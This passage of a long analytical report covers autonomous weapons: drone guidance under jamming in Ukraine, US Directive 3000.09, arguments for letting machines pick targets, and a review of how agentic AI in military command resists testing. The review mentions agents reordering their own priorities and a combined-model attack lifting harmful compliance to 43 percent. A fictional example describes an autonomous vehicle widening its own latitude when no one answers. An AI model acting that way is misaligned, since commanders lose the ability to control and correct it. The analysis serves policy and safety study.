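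CSIS also found that crews often needed one or two drones per target instead of eight or nine. This is consistent with the reported success rates. If each drone succeeds with probability p, a crew needs 1/p drones on average, which is 5 to 10 at the old rates and about 1.3 to 1.4 at the new ones. However, the same people could have supplied both findings, so they may not be independent evidence.

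Success was defined fairly loosely. Ukrainian forces expected the drone to strike within a "reasonable radius", not at a specific point on the target, and the study's executive summary does not give that radius. A near miss may wreck a parked lorry, but an attack on a tank often depends on hitting a weak spot, so the figures can't be read as the share of targets destroyed. They also come from interviews, some with companies that sell the technology, rather than from a trial in which similar crews flew both kinds of drone against the same jamming.

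Even so, the direction of the result is easy to believe. If most attacks fail because the pilot loses the video feed in the final dive, a drone that can finish the dive alone should succeed far more often. Flying it also takes less skill. CSIS found that people could learn to use the autonomous features in 30 minutes to a day.

The study found that people still made the decisions to engage, and that operators could override the autonomous functions. But the guidance is mainly meant to keep a drone flying after its link fails, and by then the operator can no longer override it or call off the attack.

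### Why others were less impressed

The Institute for the Study of War concluded in June 2025 that neither side had yet used AI-enabled drones at scale. One Ukrainian manufacturer, who had been testing machine vision for almost two years, called the technology "raw" and said it worked "mediocrely" on the small drones used along the front. These drones had trouble following moving targets, and their cameras couldn't recognise a target at 500 metres. Another company's chief executive said Russian jammers along the front made it hard to stay connected from launch, so some drones presumably never got near enough to lock on.

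Scale explains part of the disagreement. CSIS reports that Ukraine began buying 10,000 AI-enhanced drones in 2024, when it built nearly 2 million drones in total. Even a very effective device would hardly have changed the war at half a percent of production.

The two accounts may also differ because they cover different sets of drones. Suppose jamming lets only 40 percent of drones get close enough to lock on, and 75 percent of those succeed. Then only 30 percent of all the drones launched succeed. A manufacturer could quote the 75 percent figure in good faith, while pilots would notice the 30 percent.

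Differences between cameras probably explain the conflicting distances. At a range of 500 metres, a basic wide-angle camera with 640 pixels across and a 90-degree view covers a strip a kilometre wide. A lorry 7 metres long fills between 4 and 5 pixels, too few to tell it from a shed. A camera with 1,920 pixels across and a 30-degree view gives the same lorry about 50 pixels at 500 metres and 25 at 1 km. The manufacturer said that guidance usually did work on larger, longer-range fixed-wing drones, which can carry better cameras. CSIS's numbers are plausible for good equipment in good conditions, but they are a poor guide to the average small drone of early 2025.

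### How far autonomy had gone by late 2026

The technology improved over the next year. *Defining Autonomy*, published by CSIS in mid-2026, reported that automatic target recognition and navigation aids were routine in Ukraine, but that nobody had fielded a drone that could do everything itself once given a goal, from planning its route to choosing how to strike. A typical attack with one small drone still took three to six people, including a pilot and a commander who decided whether to engage. Ukraine's first attack without infantry, near Kharkiv in December 2024, used dozens of ground robots and drones, but people operated them remotely.

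The V2U, a Russian attack drone, came closest to attacking without human control. Ukrainian intelligence reported that Russia used it in February 2025, and in May a Ukrainian electronic-warfare expert described what appears to be the same drone. It carried a 3 kg warhead up to 80 km, recognised its fellow drones by their coloured wings, and reportedly selected its own targets without anyone authorising the final strike. Russia was launching 30 to 50 a day in groups of two to six, still in test configurations. That is at most 1,500 a month, while Ukraine alone uses hundreds of thousands of drones of all kinds.

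*Defining Autonomy* also says that Russia is "already fielding fully autonomous systems", which contradicts this unless the two statements use different standards. The Pentagon defines a weapon as autonomous if it can select and engage targets without further help, even if it selects them badly. The V2U probably meets that definition, though most of the evidence comes from Russia's enemy, Ukraine. CSIS's own standard is higher and includes planning the mission.

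An older and weaker claim comes from a 2021 UN report, which described Turkish Kargu-2 drones in Libya attacking convoys and retreating fighters without a data connection to an operator. Some analysts took this as the first use of a fully autonomous weapon, but the manufacturer disputes that. The lack of a connection also doesn't prove that the drones were fully autonomous, since an operator could have picked the target before the link went down.

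Autonomy is more useful in longer-range drones, because they spend more of their flight far from their pilots. In Operation Spiderweb, in June 2025, Ukraine used small drones to attack airfields deep inside Russia. Just Security reports that operators selected the targets on their screens, but that each drone could adjust its path and find its target if the signal dropped. A month earlier, a Ukrainian start-up had announced the first autonomous missions of GOGOL-M, a larger drone that carries two small attack drones up to 300 km. Ukraine's digital minister said it could find and strike targets by itself. While testing continued, the Institute for the Study of War considered it unclear how autonomous the system really was.

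The best evidence for the end of 2026 is indirect and comes from the Starshield speed limits, which disrupted both interceptors and medium-range strikes. Dropouts of 10 to 20 seconds would have done much less harm if most of these aircraft had been able to finish their missions without contact.

Onboard guidance gives an interceptor little help with gaps that long. Suppose an interceptor and a jet drone approach each other at a combined 800 km/h, and the interceptor can lock on at 1 km. It would reach that range 4.5 seconds before impact, but the two would close 2.2 km during a 10-second dropout. The interceptor would have to find the drone again after the gap, or detect it from much farther away. Some interceptors are designed to do this. Merops, an American interceptor that Poland and Romania began to deploy in November 2025, uses AI to navigate when satellite and radio links are jammed,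 according to the Associated Press. Interceptors are also good candidates for autonomy, because a fast object on a known attack route is much less likely to be civilian than a lorry on a road.

By late 2026, machines routinely helped with navigation, recognition and the final approach. Machines that chose their own targets were in use but rare, and the clearest case was Russian.

### Staying connected by cable

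Both armies adopted the fibre-optic drones described earlier as a simpler answer to jamming while they waited for machine vision to improve. Wire-guided missiles have used the same idea for decades. According to the Institute for the Study of War, Russian fibre-optic drones began to cause Ukraine serious problems in mid-2024 because they were resistant to jamming, precise and easy to produce in quantity. A year later Ukraine was still racing to match Russia's production.

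A fibre-optic link gives a human much more control than AI guidance does. The pilot sees clear video until impact, and a command crosses 20 km of fibre in about a tenth of a millisecond. If a bus stops beside the target in the last few seconds, the pilot can still steer away, whereas a drone that has locked onto the target by itself will still hit it.

Fibre's disadvantages grow with distance. A strike 200 km behind the front would need about 20 kg of fibre and spool, several times the weight of the V2U's warhead, while a guidance module weighs the same however far the drone flies. A drone on a cable can't turn sharply, so fibre is also a poor choice for chasing a jet drone. Fibre suits the short-range attacks in which terminal guidance works best, so an army can often choose between the two. Beyond a few tens of kilometres, the practical choices are a satellite link or more autonomy.

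A drone controlled through a fibre-optic cable also loses contact if the cable breaks. A radio drone may regain contact when it leaves the jammed area, but a drone with a broken cable cannot unless it also carries a radio. Its designers still have to decide whether it should land, return or continue after losing contact.

Fibre also does not reduce the need for soldiers, because each drone needs a pilot within cable range for the whole flight. CSIS found that Ukraine pursued autonomy mainly to take its soldiers out of direct combat, since Russia has many more of them. Fibre would considerably weaken the argument for autonomy if jamming were the only problem, but it does much less to help an army that is short of soldiers.

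### What the Pentagon's rules require

The United States wrote rules for lost links well before the war in Ukraine. A sentence in the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2012), the first version of Directive 3000.09, required designers of semi-autonomous weapons on uncrewed platforms to ensure that a weapon with degraded or lost communications would engage only targets that an authorised person had already selected. In the terms used above, such a weapon could return, wait or continue, but not search. The 2023 version of the directive leaves that sentence out.

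| | 2012 | 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Lost communications | No new targets for semi-autonomous weapons on uncrewed platforms | No equivalent sentence |
| Limits on each engagement | The time the commander and operator intended | The intended time and area, and other relevant constraints |
| If the weapon can't stay within the limits | End the engagement or ask the operator | End the engagement or ask the operator |
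| Supervised autonomous defences exempt from senior review | Defence of crewed sites and platforms, but not by selecting people as targets | Defence against equipment, now also by networked weapons and for uncrewed vehicles and vessels |

The omission is a smaller concession than it looks. In 2012 the sentence was one of the conditions for avoiding a special review. A weapon outside those conditions needed approval from three senior officials before formal development and again before fielding. So the directive stopped a semi-autonomous weapon from starting to search for targets when its link failed, but it left a way to seek approval for a weapon that searched.

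The 2023 version's definitions lead to nearly the same result. A semi-autonomous weapon is exempt from the senior review only if its designers don't intend it to work autonomously in any mode. A drone that looks for its own targets when the link drops has such a mode, so it needs the review. Breaking Defense reported that the rewrite added a flowchart and a working group to guide officials through the process, but no major new limits on autonomous weapons.

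The 2023 text is still less explicit than the 2012 sentence, which stated plainly what a drone must not do under jamming. An engineer now has to work that out from a definition that depends on what the designers intended. If a fault made a semi-autonomous drone pick a new target after losing contact, its design would have broken the 2012 rule, but under the 2023 text the same event would count as a failure. The directive includes jamming and degraded communications among the causes of failure, but it calls on designers to reduce the risk to acceptable levels, not to remove it.

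The rule on time and area matters more for weapons permitted to search for targets. Without a link, a drone can't receive instructions from its operator, so it has to end the engagement when it reaches either limit. Until then, the rule doesn't stop it from selecting targets.

Suppose a commander lets a drone search an area for ten minutes, and its link fails immediately. A road through the area carries 30 civilian vehicles an hour, and the software has a 2 percent chance of mistaking each one for a military vehicle. Five vehicles pass in ten minutes, so the chance of at least one mistake is about 10 percent. In an hour-long search, 30 vehicles would pass and the chance would rise to about 45 percent. The limits reduce the danger only if commanders consider the traffic when setting them.

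The directive may not cover a fibre-optic drone, because both versions exempt munitions that an operator guides manually and give wire-guided munitions as an example. Adding an automatic target lock to the drone would probably bring it under the directive.

Officials sometimes describe the policy as stricter than it is. NOTUS's *The U.S. Military’s AI Policy Is Up For Debate* quotes a defence official who said the directive maintains that a human operator "has always been in the loop". The directive's policy section requires "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". It also sets out an approval process for weapons that act without further human intervention, which would be unnecessary if a person always had to approve each shot.

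It is hard to tell how the review works in practice. DefenseScoop's *Senator questions Pentagon’s plan to revise autonomous weapons policy* (2026) notes that the Pentagon has said little about how it applies the directive to particular weapons. Just Security knew of no reports that the United States had deployed a fully autonomous offensive weapon, but it also knew of no official statement ruling that out.

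### The 2026 revision

On 5 June 2026, President Trump ordered the Pentagon to update the directive. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) set a deadline of 90 days, or about 3 September, and required a review every year after that. In late July, Just Security described the update as still pending.

Michael Horowitz, who ran the aircraft-identification experiment with Lauren Kahn and had helped write the Biden administration's policies, told Breaking Defense that he saw more continuity than change. Senator Ruben Gallego worried that a hurried rewrite would weaken testing. In a letter on 12 June, reported by DefenseScoop, he warned that an adversary could manipulate hastily fielded weapons into causing an incident that led a host country to close its bases or airspace to American forces. An enemy could do this to a drone that starts to search when it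 loses contact, by jamming it and then showing it a decoy beside something the Americans didn't want to hit.

Congress was working on its own rules. The Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026) reports that in June the Senate Armed Services Committee approved a draft defence bill that would write the 2023 review process into law. The bill would require autonomous weapons to have a way for people to intervene or end an engagement, a fail-safe that allows manual control, and records of how they selected targets. The Pentagon's operational testing office would check that the weapons work against an enemy who adapts, although the Pentagon's budget request would cut that office's funding by two-thirds. The House committee's version would instead extend the directive to mission planning, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Congress Wants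 Controls on How AI is Used for Targeting and Planning*. That would bring the directive closer to covering the software CSIS wanted included.

Neither the memorandum nor the Senate draft, as reported, settles what a weapon should do when its link fails. The memorandum requires AI systems to be controllable, which it defines as the ability to monitor a system and "take corrective action as needed". Nobody can monitor or correct a drone that is out of contact. If the requirement applies throughout a flight, the drone must stop attacking when its link drops, and an enemy can defeat it with a jammer. If limits set before launch satisfy the requirement, the drone can keep searching until it reaches them.

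The Senate's wording leaves the same gap. A timer that ends the search after ten minutes would still work under jamming because it needs no radio. But if the bus arrives three minutes into the search, the drone could still attack it during the remaining seven.

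## The case for delegating decisions to machines

Anyone who wants armed forces to use weapons that select their own targets has to argue that forbidding them would be worse. The argument has four premises:

- Some threats leave too little time for a person to approve each shot.
- Command links will fail in a war against a capable enemy.
- An opponent may delegate first, and win because of it.
- Refusing to delegate also costs lives.

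*Principles for the Combat Employment of Weapon Systems with Autonomous Functionalities* (Work, 2021) makes the most careful version of this case. Work, US deputy secretary of defense from 2014 to 2017, would let weapons select targets only within limits that a commander has set. The military historian Lacey (2026) goes much further in *Humanity's Last Order*. He expects AI to control military operations entirely after 2030, at least in the decisive early battles.

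### Too little time: the precedent of air defence

The time premise is strongest in missile defence. In the Patriot example that opened this account, the commander had 40 seconds to decide. If 20 missiles arrived together and the commander needed five seconds for each, he or she could approve shots at only eight in time. Standing permission to shoot at anything that flies like a ballistic missile would cover all 20.

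Armed forces accepted this reasoning decades ago. Research traces it to the kamikaze raids off Okinawa in 1945 and then to the threat of atomic bombers. From the late 1950s, an American system called SAGE combined reports from many radars, plotted the intruders and showed its operators which defences could reach them, but the operators still gave the order. In the 1980s, Patriot and the Navy's Aegis added an automatic mode for raids too large for people to handle, with the crew "on the loop", supervising the system and able to intervene.

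Missile defence is easier to delegate to machines than attacks on ground targets, for three reasons. First, the targets are easy to distinguish, since a ballistic missile has a speed and path that no airliner can match. Second, the system guards a known ship or site, and the military can often warn civilian aircraft away. Third, the threat is clear, because the missile's path shows roughly where it will hit, and people there may die if the defenders wait for more evidence. By contrast, a lorry parked in a village looks like other lorries, has civilians living around it, and may not be about to harm anyone.

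The Cold War mine CAPTOR shows how much can be delegated to a machine in favourable conditions. The US Navy anchored it in deep water, where it listened for submarines, ignored surface ships and, without human approval, released a torpedo at any hostile submarine it detected. Work considers the risk of a mistake extremely low, because there were no civilian objects at that depth and friendly submarines knew where the minefields were.

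Even air defence can go wrong when one of the favourable conditions is missing, as in the Patriot shootdowns of 2003, when many friendly aircraft were flying.

The commander could approve firing on the whole raid at once instead of making 20 separate decisions. That would accept most of the case for delegation, because a person would authorise a class of target, in one area, for a short time, and the machine would choose which missile to shoot first. The remaining dispute is about how wide such a permission can safely be.

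### Failing links

An enemy with a jammer can stop any weapon that needs approval at the last moment. But losing the link also prevents a commander from correcting a weapon's mistake, which is a reason for caution about delegating. The American military had to weigh these risks with LOCAAS, a small missile designed in the 1990s to hunt mobile launchers. It could fly 70 miles, search 62 square miles and destroy anything that matched its library of approved targets. The tests succeeded, but according to Work the Pentagon never fielded it, because leaders thought the risk of hitting the wrong thing was too high, especially in long or wide searches. A data link would have let an operator check each target, but it would have cost more and given an enemy something to attack.

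Work cites LOCAAS as proof that the Pentagon can restrain itself. LOCAAS also shows that unreliable links alone did not persuade the Pentagon to let a missile search for its own targets. Such links are a good reason to let a weapon finish an attack on a target that a person has selected. Letting it search needs a further justification, such as an empty area or a target that nothing else resembles.

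### An opponent who delegates first

Lacey writes that any military that keeps people in the loop, or even on the loop, "will lose". His prediction depends on artificial general intelligence (AGI), which he defines as models that can do every cognitive task at least as well as people. He expects AGI by 2035 at the latest, but notes that many analysts think such forecasts underestimate friction and bottlenecks. He calls today's AI "narrow", which fits poorly with his observation that Anthropic's models write as much as 80 percent of their code.

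Speed alone supports his conclusion only in some fights. Suppose two ships detect each other at the same moment, and their missiles fly at 1,000 km/h. One ship's software fires after 5 seconds, and the other ship's captain fires after 60. If the ships are 60 km apart, the first missile takes 216 seconds to arrive, so the captain fires well before it hits. At 15 km, it takes 54 seconds and hits one second before the captain would have fired. The faster decision wins this duel only if it saves more time than the missile takes to arrive.

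Wars also last longer than duels, and a state that loses the first exchange can still have factories, allies and a reason to fight on. Lacey could reply that an AGI would decide better as well as faster, so a person who checked its orders would add errors along with delay. This is his best argument, and it would be hard to rebut for most tactical decisions if its premise were true. An army would still need evidence that its own system would decide better than people in the conditions of the next war. Someone would also have to decide what the war was for, and Lacey himself wants officers to study war more deeply so that they can tell the machines what to achieve.

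If each side delegates decisions to machines because it fears the other will do so first, neither gains an advantage and both suffer more accidents. That fear is therefore a reason to seek an agreement as well as a reason to hurry. The usual objection is that neither side could check the other's compliance, because a software change can turn a supervised drone into an autonomous one. The objection is serious, but it is stronger against a total ban than against limits on things the other side can see, such as where weapons are stationed.

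### The cost of refusing

Work argues that people make many of the mistakes that critics fear from machines. He cites an analysis of the war in Afghanistan that found misidentified targets accounted for about half of the civilian casualties US forces caused, and that people made most of these errors.

He also points to the long improvement in accuracy. Half of the American bombs dropped on Germany in the Second World War landed more than 3,300 feet, or about a kilometre, from their targets. If misses scatter evenly in all directions, following the usual bell curve, the share of bombs landing within a distance r is:

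1 − 0.5^((r / CEP)²)

Circular error probable (CEP) is the radius around the target within which half the bombs fall. About one bomb in 1,600 lands within 30 metres of its target when the CEP is 1 km, compared with 998 in 1,000 when it is 10 metres. Greater accuracy lets a force use fewer bombs and smaller warheads, which will usually kill fewer people nearby.

Work thinks strict rules about human control could reverse some of this. The CBU-105, an air-dropped weapon the US used in Iraq in 2003, releases 40 small munitions over a group of vehicles, and each picks its own vehicle within seconds. Supervising every munition would take 40 operators. If a rule required such supervision, commanders might go back to unguided bombs, which nobody can steer or stop either.

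Most of this evidence concerns guidance, however. In Work's examples of improved accuracy, a person usually chose the target and the machine helped to hit it. The two American missiles he describes as searching an area for their own targets were never used in combat. He concludes that weapons with autonomous functions have operated "safely and reliably" for eight decades, but this overstates Patriot's record and offers little evidence about weapons that search for targets among civilians.

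Delegating to a machine with a lower error rate may not save lives if it leads to more attacks. Suppose people pick the wrong target in 4 attacks out of 100 and software does so in 2. If delegation lets a force make 300 attacks instead of 100, the number of wrong targets rises from 4 to 6. The extra attacks might save lives by ending the war sooner, but that claim needs its own evidence.

### Context and responsibility

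In August 2009 Ray Ramos was leading a platoon of US Army Rangers, 20 hours into a firefight in the mountains of Afghanistan. Radio intercepts indicated that the enemy was closing in, his snipers reported movement, and his machine-gun team confirmed it. He authorised the team to fire, and they wounded two Rangers. In *We Shot the Wrong People*, Ramos (2026) accepts that software might have helped by flagging contradictions between the reports, but he still thinks a person should make the decision.

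His reason is that lawful judgement depends on context. A child crouching by a road may be playing, hiding, hurt or planting a bomb, and a soldier has to infer which from the whole scene. Ramos thinks autonomous weapons may work at high altitude or on the open ocean, where there is little to misidentify, but not in close combat on the ground. This resembles the distinction drawn above between air defence and attack, and it is the most persuasive part of his case. He is less convincing when he argues that AI can never judge because it only computes. In his own story, a skilled person with good information makes the wrong judgement, and whether software would do better or worse on a given street would have to be tested.

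Under Work's principles, a person instead makes the legal judgement about the whole attack before launching it, and no machine makes one. This works if the facts the person relied on stay true until the weapon hits. They usually will for a missile that flies for 30 seconds towards a warship, but they may not for a drone that circles a town for an hour.

Ramos immediately told his commander that he had made the decision and was responsible for it. Critics of autonomous weapons worry that nobody could say this after a machine's mistake, since the commander did not choose the target, the programmer was far away and nobody can punish software. Supporters reply that somebody always decided to use the weapon. According to Work, responsibility can never pass to a machine. Nichols (2026), who has commanded dozens of AI agents as a hobby, agrees in *Stop Using AI. Start Commanding It*. He wants the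 Pentagon to treat agents as subordinates, but he accepts that they cannot answer for their actions as soldiers do, so commanders must take responsibility for every risk.

This settles who takes the blame, but the blame is fair only if the officer could have foreseen how the weapon would behave. Work recognises this and requires anyone who authorises such a weapon to know how it is expected to perform in the conditions where it will fight. That may be possible for a weapon with a simple target library, but it is much harder for newer AI. Nichols cites test results in which Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview completed a 30-hour robotics task six times out of six, but twice failed a ten-second task that a model three years older had solved. A commander can usually assume that a lieutenant who can do a hard job can also do an easy one, but that assumption is unsafe for an AI agent.

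### The review of 240 testing practices

*Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control* (Richard, Frase and colleagues, 2026) examines whether existing tests can give commanders the knowledge they need. It draws 240 testing practices from 26 documents, mostly American, British and NATO, and identifies eight assumptions behind them about the system under test. It concludes that AI agents weaken all eight.

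| What established tests assume | Why an AI agent weakens it |
|---|---|
| A few cases can stand for a whole class of behaviour. | The agent puts together new sequences of actions as it works. |
| Testers know what information the system will receive. | The agent chooses which sources to consult. |
| The system's connections are fixed. | Tools, databases and other agents can join after the test. |
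| Repeated runs are independent samples of a stable process. | Each step feeds the next, so small differences can grow. |
| Results stay valid until someone declares a change. | Memory can change the agent's behaviour without a software update. |
| The goal stays the same. | The agent may reorder its priorities. |
| Tests of the parts predict the whole. | Agents exchange free text that no specification covers. |
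| A person can supervise the system. | The operator may lack the time or understanding to step in. |

One of their scenarios shows the problem with testing decisions by class. An agent that allocates units proposes moving a maintenance unit to another support area. It also proposes moving the unit that screens the main attack, an hour before the attack starts. A tester who classes both as "move a unit" could check only the first move, which is harmless, and approve the agent to make the second.

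The assumptions about repeated runs and lasting evidence matter most for statistics. If a system never breaks a rule in 300 trials, a tester can be 95 percent confident that it breaks the rule less than about 1 percent of the time, provided the trials are independent and the system stays the same. An agent that remembers last week's operation is no longer quite the same system that passed the test, even if its version number has not changed.

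Test results for individual agents can also fail to hold when the agents are combined. In a 2024 experiment that the review cites, two language models each complied with less than 3 percent of harmful requests when attacked separately, but the rate was 43 percent when an attacker used them together.

Richard and colleagues do not conclude that testing is useless. A broad claim, such as "this agent is safe for use in a headquarters", lacks support, but testers could support narrower claims if the methods mature:

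- The agent is fit for one stated role under stated conditions.
- Evaluators can recognise an unsafe sequence of steps, even when the final answer looks acceptable.
- Separate software checks the most serious actions against fixed rules, and blocks any that break them.
- Testers have measured how much the agent's behaviour varies from one run to the next.

The check by separate software is probably the most useful to a commander, because nobody has to predict what the agent will propose. If a strike order needs an officer's digital signature to leave the headquarters, an agent with a bad plan cannot send one unsigned, provided the check itself is sound. But a rule like "no excessive harm to civilians" is much harder to program than "no strikes without a signature."

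Some evidence about an agent can come only from using it, so the review recommends that each approval to field one have an expiry condition and a named owner. An army might approve an agent for 90 days, or until someone connects it to a new database, and then test it again.

The review draws only on public documents and about a dozen interviews, and it infers most of the weaknesses from how agents work instead of measuring them in a headquarters. It also leaves out simple rule-based systems, so its conclusions apply much more to Agent Network and similar software than to a missile with a fixed target library. It identifies the problem with human supervision but does not assess possible solutions. It concludes that promises of human oversight currently rest on an operator being present, without evidence that the operator can exercise that oversight.

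### Mission command for people and machines

Armies have long had to rely on subordinates whose behaviour they cannot fully predict. *Automation and the Future of Command and Control* traces mission command to the Prussian general Helmuth von Moltke, who faced battlefields too large for one person to direct.

Mission command requires competent commanders and subordinates "in an environment of mutual trust and shared understanding", according to US Army doctrine quoted in *Mission Command's Asymmetric Advantage Through AI-Driven Data Management* (Matei and Reed, 2025). Officers build that trust over years of common training. In 2020 the analyst Robert Bunker assessed whether machines could meet such conditions, and *Meaningful Human Command* (Hepworth, Assaad and colleagues, 2026) revised his assessment.

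| Condition | What it asks of a subordinate | Bunker, 2020 | Hepworth and colleagues, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mutual trust | Rely on the commander, and be reliable in return | No | No |
| Shared understanding | See the problem as the commander sees it | Partly | Yes, in a functional sense |
| Commander's intent | Grasp the purpose behind the order | Partly | Yes |
| Mission orders | Work out how to achieve a stated result | Partly | Yes |
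| Disciplined initiative | Act alone, but within the purpose | Partly | Yes, within set bounds |
| Risk acceptance | Take reasonable risks | Yes | Yes |

The answers in the newer column are more optimistic than the evidence supports. AI has improved since 2020, and current models can follow an order in plain English. But Hepworth and colleagues support their revisions mainly with a fictional mission, in which they decided that the machine would understand its orders. The "Yes" for risk also means less than it would for a lieutenant, because a machine can calculate a risk but does not have to live with the result.

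A commander can tell a trusted captain to "stop the launchers" and rely on the captain to understand what the commander would never want done. A machine may lack that understanding, so the commander has to spell out much more of it in the order.

### A sample order

An order to a machine can limit the area, the time, the type of target and the number of shots, and it can expire. Suppose a brigade has to cross a bridge, and enemy rocket launchers are hiding to the east. A commander sends an armed drone with this order:

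| Limit | Order |
|---|---|
| Area | A box 5 km by 4 km, except for a circle of 500 metres around a village |
| Time | Attack only between 14:10 and 14:40, while the brigade crosses |
| Target type | One listed model of rocket launcher, and only with its tubes raised |
| Shots | Two at most, although the drone carries four missiles |
| Expiry | All permission to fire ends 15 minutes after the last genuine message from headquarters |

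The drone loses contact at 14:18, so its permission ends at 14:33 unless contact returns.

| Time | What happens | May the drone fire? |
|---|---|---|
| 14:21 | A listed launcher raises its tubes inside the box. | Yes. This is its first shot. |
| 14:23 | An identical launcher does so 300 metres outside the box. | No, because of the area. |
| 14:25 | A lorry carrying long pipes crosses the box. | No, because of the target type. |
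| 14:28 | A listed launcher has its tubes raised, but its crew are walking away with their hands up. | Yes. This is its second shot. |
| 14:31 | Another listed launcher raises its tubes inside the box. | No, because it has used both shots. |
| 14:35 | The same launcher fires at the bridge. | No, because it has used both shots and its permission has ended. |

At 14:28 the order permits an attack that a person watching the video should probably refuse, because the crew seem to be surrendering. The commander could add a rule about people with raised hands, but the software would have to recognise them, and no list of exceptions can cover every case. At 14:35 the order forbids a shot that the commander would badly want. Commanders who set tight limits have to accept some attacks they regret and some missed shots.

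The commander also cannot cancel the attack during the silence. If the two sides agree a local ceasefire at 14:24, the drone can still break it until 14:33. But the risk is limited to those nine minutes and one remaining shot, and the commander could weigh those limits before launch.

Some of these limits are more dependable than others. A clock and a counter can enforce the time, the expiry and the number of shots without target recognition or communications. The area limit depends on accurate positioning, and an enemy who shifts the drone's satellite position by 3 km could move the box over the village. The target type depends on a classifier that may mistake pipes for rocket tubes. The shot limit therefore does the most to contain a failure of the others, because the drone can still fire only two missiles. A commander using several drones has to divide the shots among them beforehand,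 since drones that have lost contact with one another can't keep a common count.

The length of the expiry is a compromise. Suppose that in any minute there is a 1 percent chance of an event, such as a ceasefire or a bus breaking down, that would make the commander cancel. The chance that such an event has happened after t minutes without contact is:

1 − e^(−0.01t)

That is about 5 percent after 5 minutes, 14 percent after 15 and 45 percent after an hour. A shorter expiry reduces this risk, but it also lets an enemy end the attack by jamming for less time. For an interceptor that flies for 30 seconds, the chance is about 0.5 percent, which is another reason air defence is the easier case.

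### "Meaningful human command"

Much of the international debate about autonomous weapons has used the phrase "meaningful human control". It has no agreed definition, but those offered commonly require trained operators, a practical way to intervene, a predictable and well-tested weapon, and clear accountability. In April 2026 Hepworth and colleagues proposed replacing it with "meaningful human command", in which a person decides why a mission happens, what it should achieve and what its limits are, and the machine works out how to carry it out. They argue that constant supervision cancels the benefits of autonomy and requires a link that an enemy can jam.

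They borrow the phrase from the researcher Kate Devitt, who in 2023 compared such limits to an advance care directive, in which a patient states which treatments to give or withhold if they can no longer speak. A commander would similarly set limits in advance for a weapon that may lose contact.

In their fictional mission, an uncrewed ground vehicle carries a badly wounded soldier to hospital. The commander chooses a partly hidden route and tells the vehicle to send a recommendation if a detour would add more than 5 percent to the journey. A fallen tree then blocks the track. The only suitable detour adds 7 percent, but the vehicle's message fails to get through. The vehicle takes the detour anyway, and the commander approves when the message arrives.

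This is sensible for an ambulance, and a good driver would do the same. But the order didn't cover what to do if nobody answered, and the vehicle gave itself more freedom. If a weapon followed the same rule, an enemy could expand what it was permitted to do by jamming it. In the sample order, a lack of response can only reduce permission, which is the safer default for weapons.

The proposal fits the way armies already assign responsibility, and it recognizes that nobody can supervise a machine without a link. However, it requires machines that can interpret a commander's purpose and behave predictably, and the testing review found that nobody can yet demonstrate this for AI agents in general. Hepworth and colleagues also list "communication, communication, and communication" among the requirements. Command needs less contact than control, but the commander and the machine must still confirm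 before they separate that the machine has understood the order.

### Autonomous Warfare Command

The United States is building an organisation around such weapons. On 30 September 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced an Autonomous Warfare Command, which a four-star officer is to lead. *Hegseth Unveils Six Major Initiatives at Quantico Speech* (2026) describes it as a functional combatant command, meaning it would cover one kind of military activity worldwide instead of one region. Each armed service will also create a component for it, according to *Hegseth, service secretaries discuss ‘generational change’ of Autonomous Warfare Command* (Myers and Tucker, 2026).

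In early December it was still a plan with a staff and deadlines. The team setting it up is called Project Agincourt, after the battle of 1415 in which English archers beat a larger French army. Its leaders are Owen West, on leave from running the Pentagon's Defense Innovation Unit, and Max Strasiser, a Navy SEAL senior chief. Vincent (2026), in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*, reports that they issued a one-page memo on 30 November with these dates:

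- 4 December 2026: send guidance to the forces, and direct the services on careers in robotics.
- 31 December 2026: consult Congress on the powers the command would need.
- 7 January 2027: nominate its first permanent commander.
- 1 October 2027: reach initial operational capability.

Creating a combatant command of this kind requires legislation. If Congress does not act, the defense secretary "can delegate available authorities as necessary", according to the memo. "Authorities" here almost certainly means administrative powers rather than permission for machines to fire, since the memo includes a request to Congress for authority over buying equipment and for powers like those of a military service.

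The approved mission is to lead the department in autonomous warfare by working with the forces and industry to "rapidly build and sustain scalable, cost-effective unmanned capabilities". It also includes "persistent combat power" and "winning the cost exchange", which means destroying targets that cost the enemy more than the weapons used to destroy them. As Vincent quotes it, the mission does not cover who may authorise an attack, which targets a machine may select, or what a weapon should do when it loses contact. Directive 3000.09 and each commander's rules of engagement would still govern those questions.

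The command could still affect them indirectly, because it may decide which drones the forces buy in large numbers. A drone without a shot counter or a way to check that a message is genuine could not carry out an order like the one above. If the command judges designs mainly by cost and quantity, it will be tempting to leave these features out.

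## Escalation faster than leaders can respond

A shot counter limits what one drone can do. An army can test that drone before a war, but it can't test how the drone will interact with the enemy's, because the enemy keeps its software secret. Two systems that each follow sensible rules could trigger each other to fire, and the shooting could spread before either government knows why it started. Paul Scharre, a former Ranger, calls this a "flash war", by analogy with the American stock market's "flash crash" of 6 May 2010.

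### The crash of 6 May 2010

The crash began with a futures contract called the E-mini, whose price follows the shares of 500 large American companies. A fund manager wanted to sell 75,000 of these contracts, worth about $4.1 billion, and left the job to a program. Many of the first buyers were high-frequency traders, firms whose computers trade in fractions of a second and seldom hold anything for long. The programs then affected each other in four steps:

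1. The fund's program sold contracts at 9 percent of the previous minute's trading volume, whatever the price, according to WatersTechnology's *Sell Algo Fuels May 6 Flash Crash*.
2. The fast traders bought for about nine minutes, then sold heavily for three to get rid of what they held.
3. Their selling raised the trading volume, so the fund's program sold faster.
4. Too few investors wanted to buy and hold, so the fast traders passed contracts back and forth among themselves, which kept the volume high.

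If 10,000 contracts change hands in a minute, the fund's rule makes it sell 900 in the next. If computers trade the same contracts among themselves until the volume reaches 50,000, the fund sells 4,500, although no new buyer has appeared. Regulators found that in one 14-second period the fast traders exchanged more than 27,000 contracts but added only about 200 to their holdings.

At 2:45:28 p.m. a safeguard at the Chicago Mercantile Exchange stopped E-mini trading for five seconds. Traders could still enter, change or cancel orders, but the exchange completed no trades. Selling pressure eased, buyers returned and the price began to recover. The exchange's owner, CME Group (2010), credits the pause with the rally. CME has an interest in praising its own safeguard, but FOW's *Big E-Mini trade on a bad day caused flash crash, say regulators* supports its account by reporting that the fund's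 program kept selling until 2:51, while prices were already rising. The recovery therefore did not depend on the original seller stopping.

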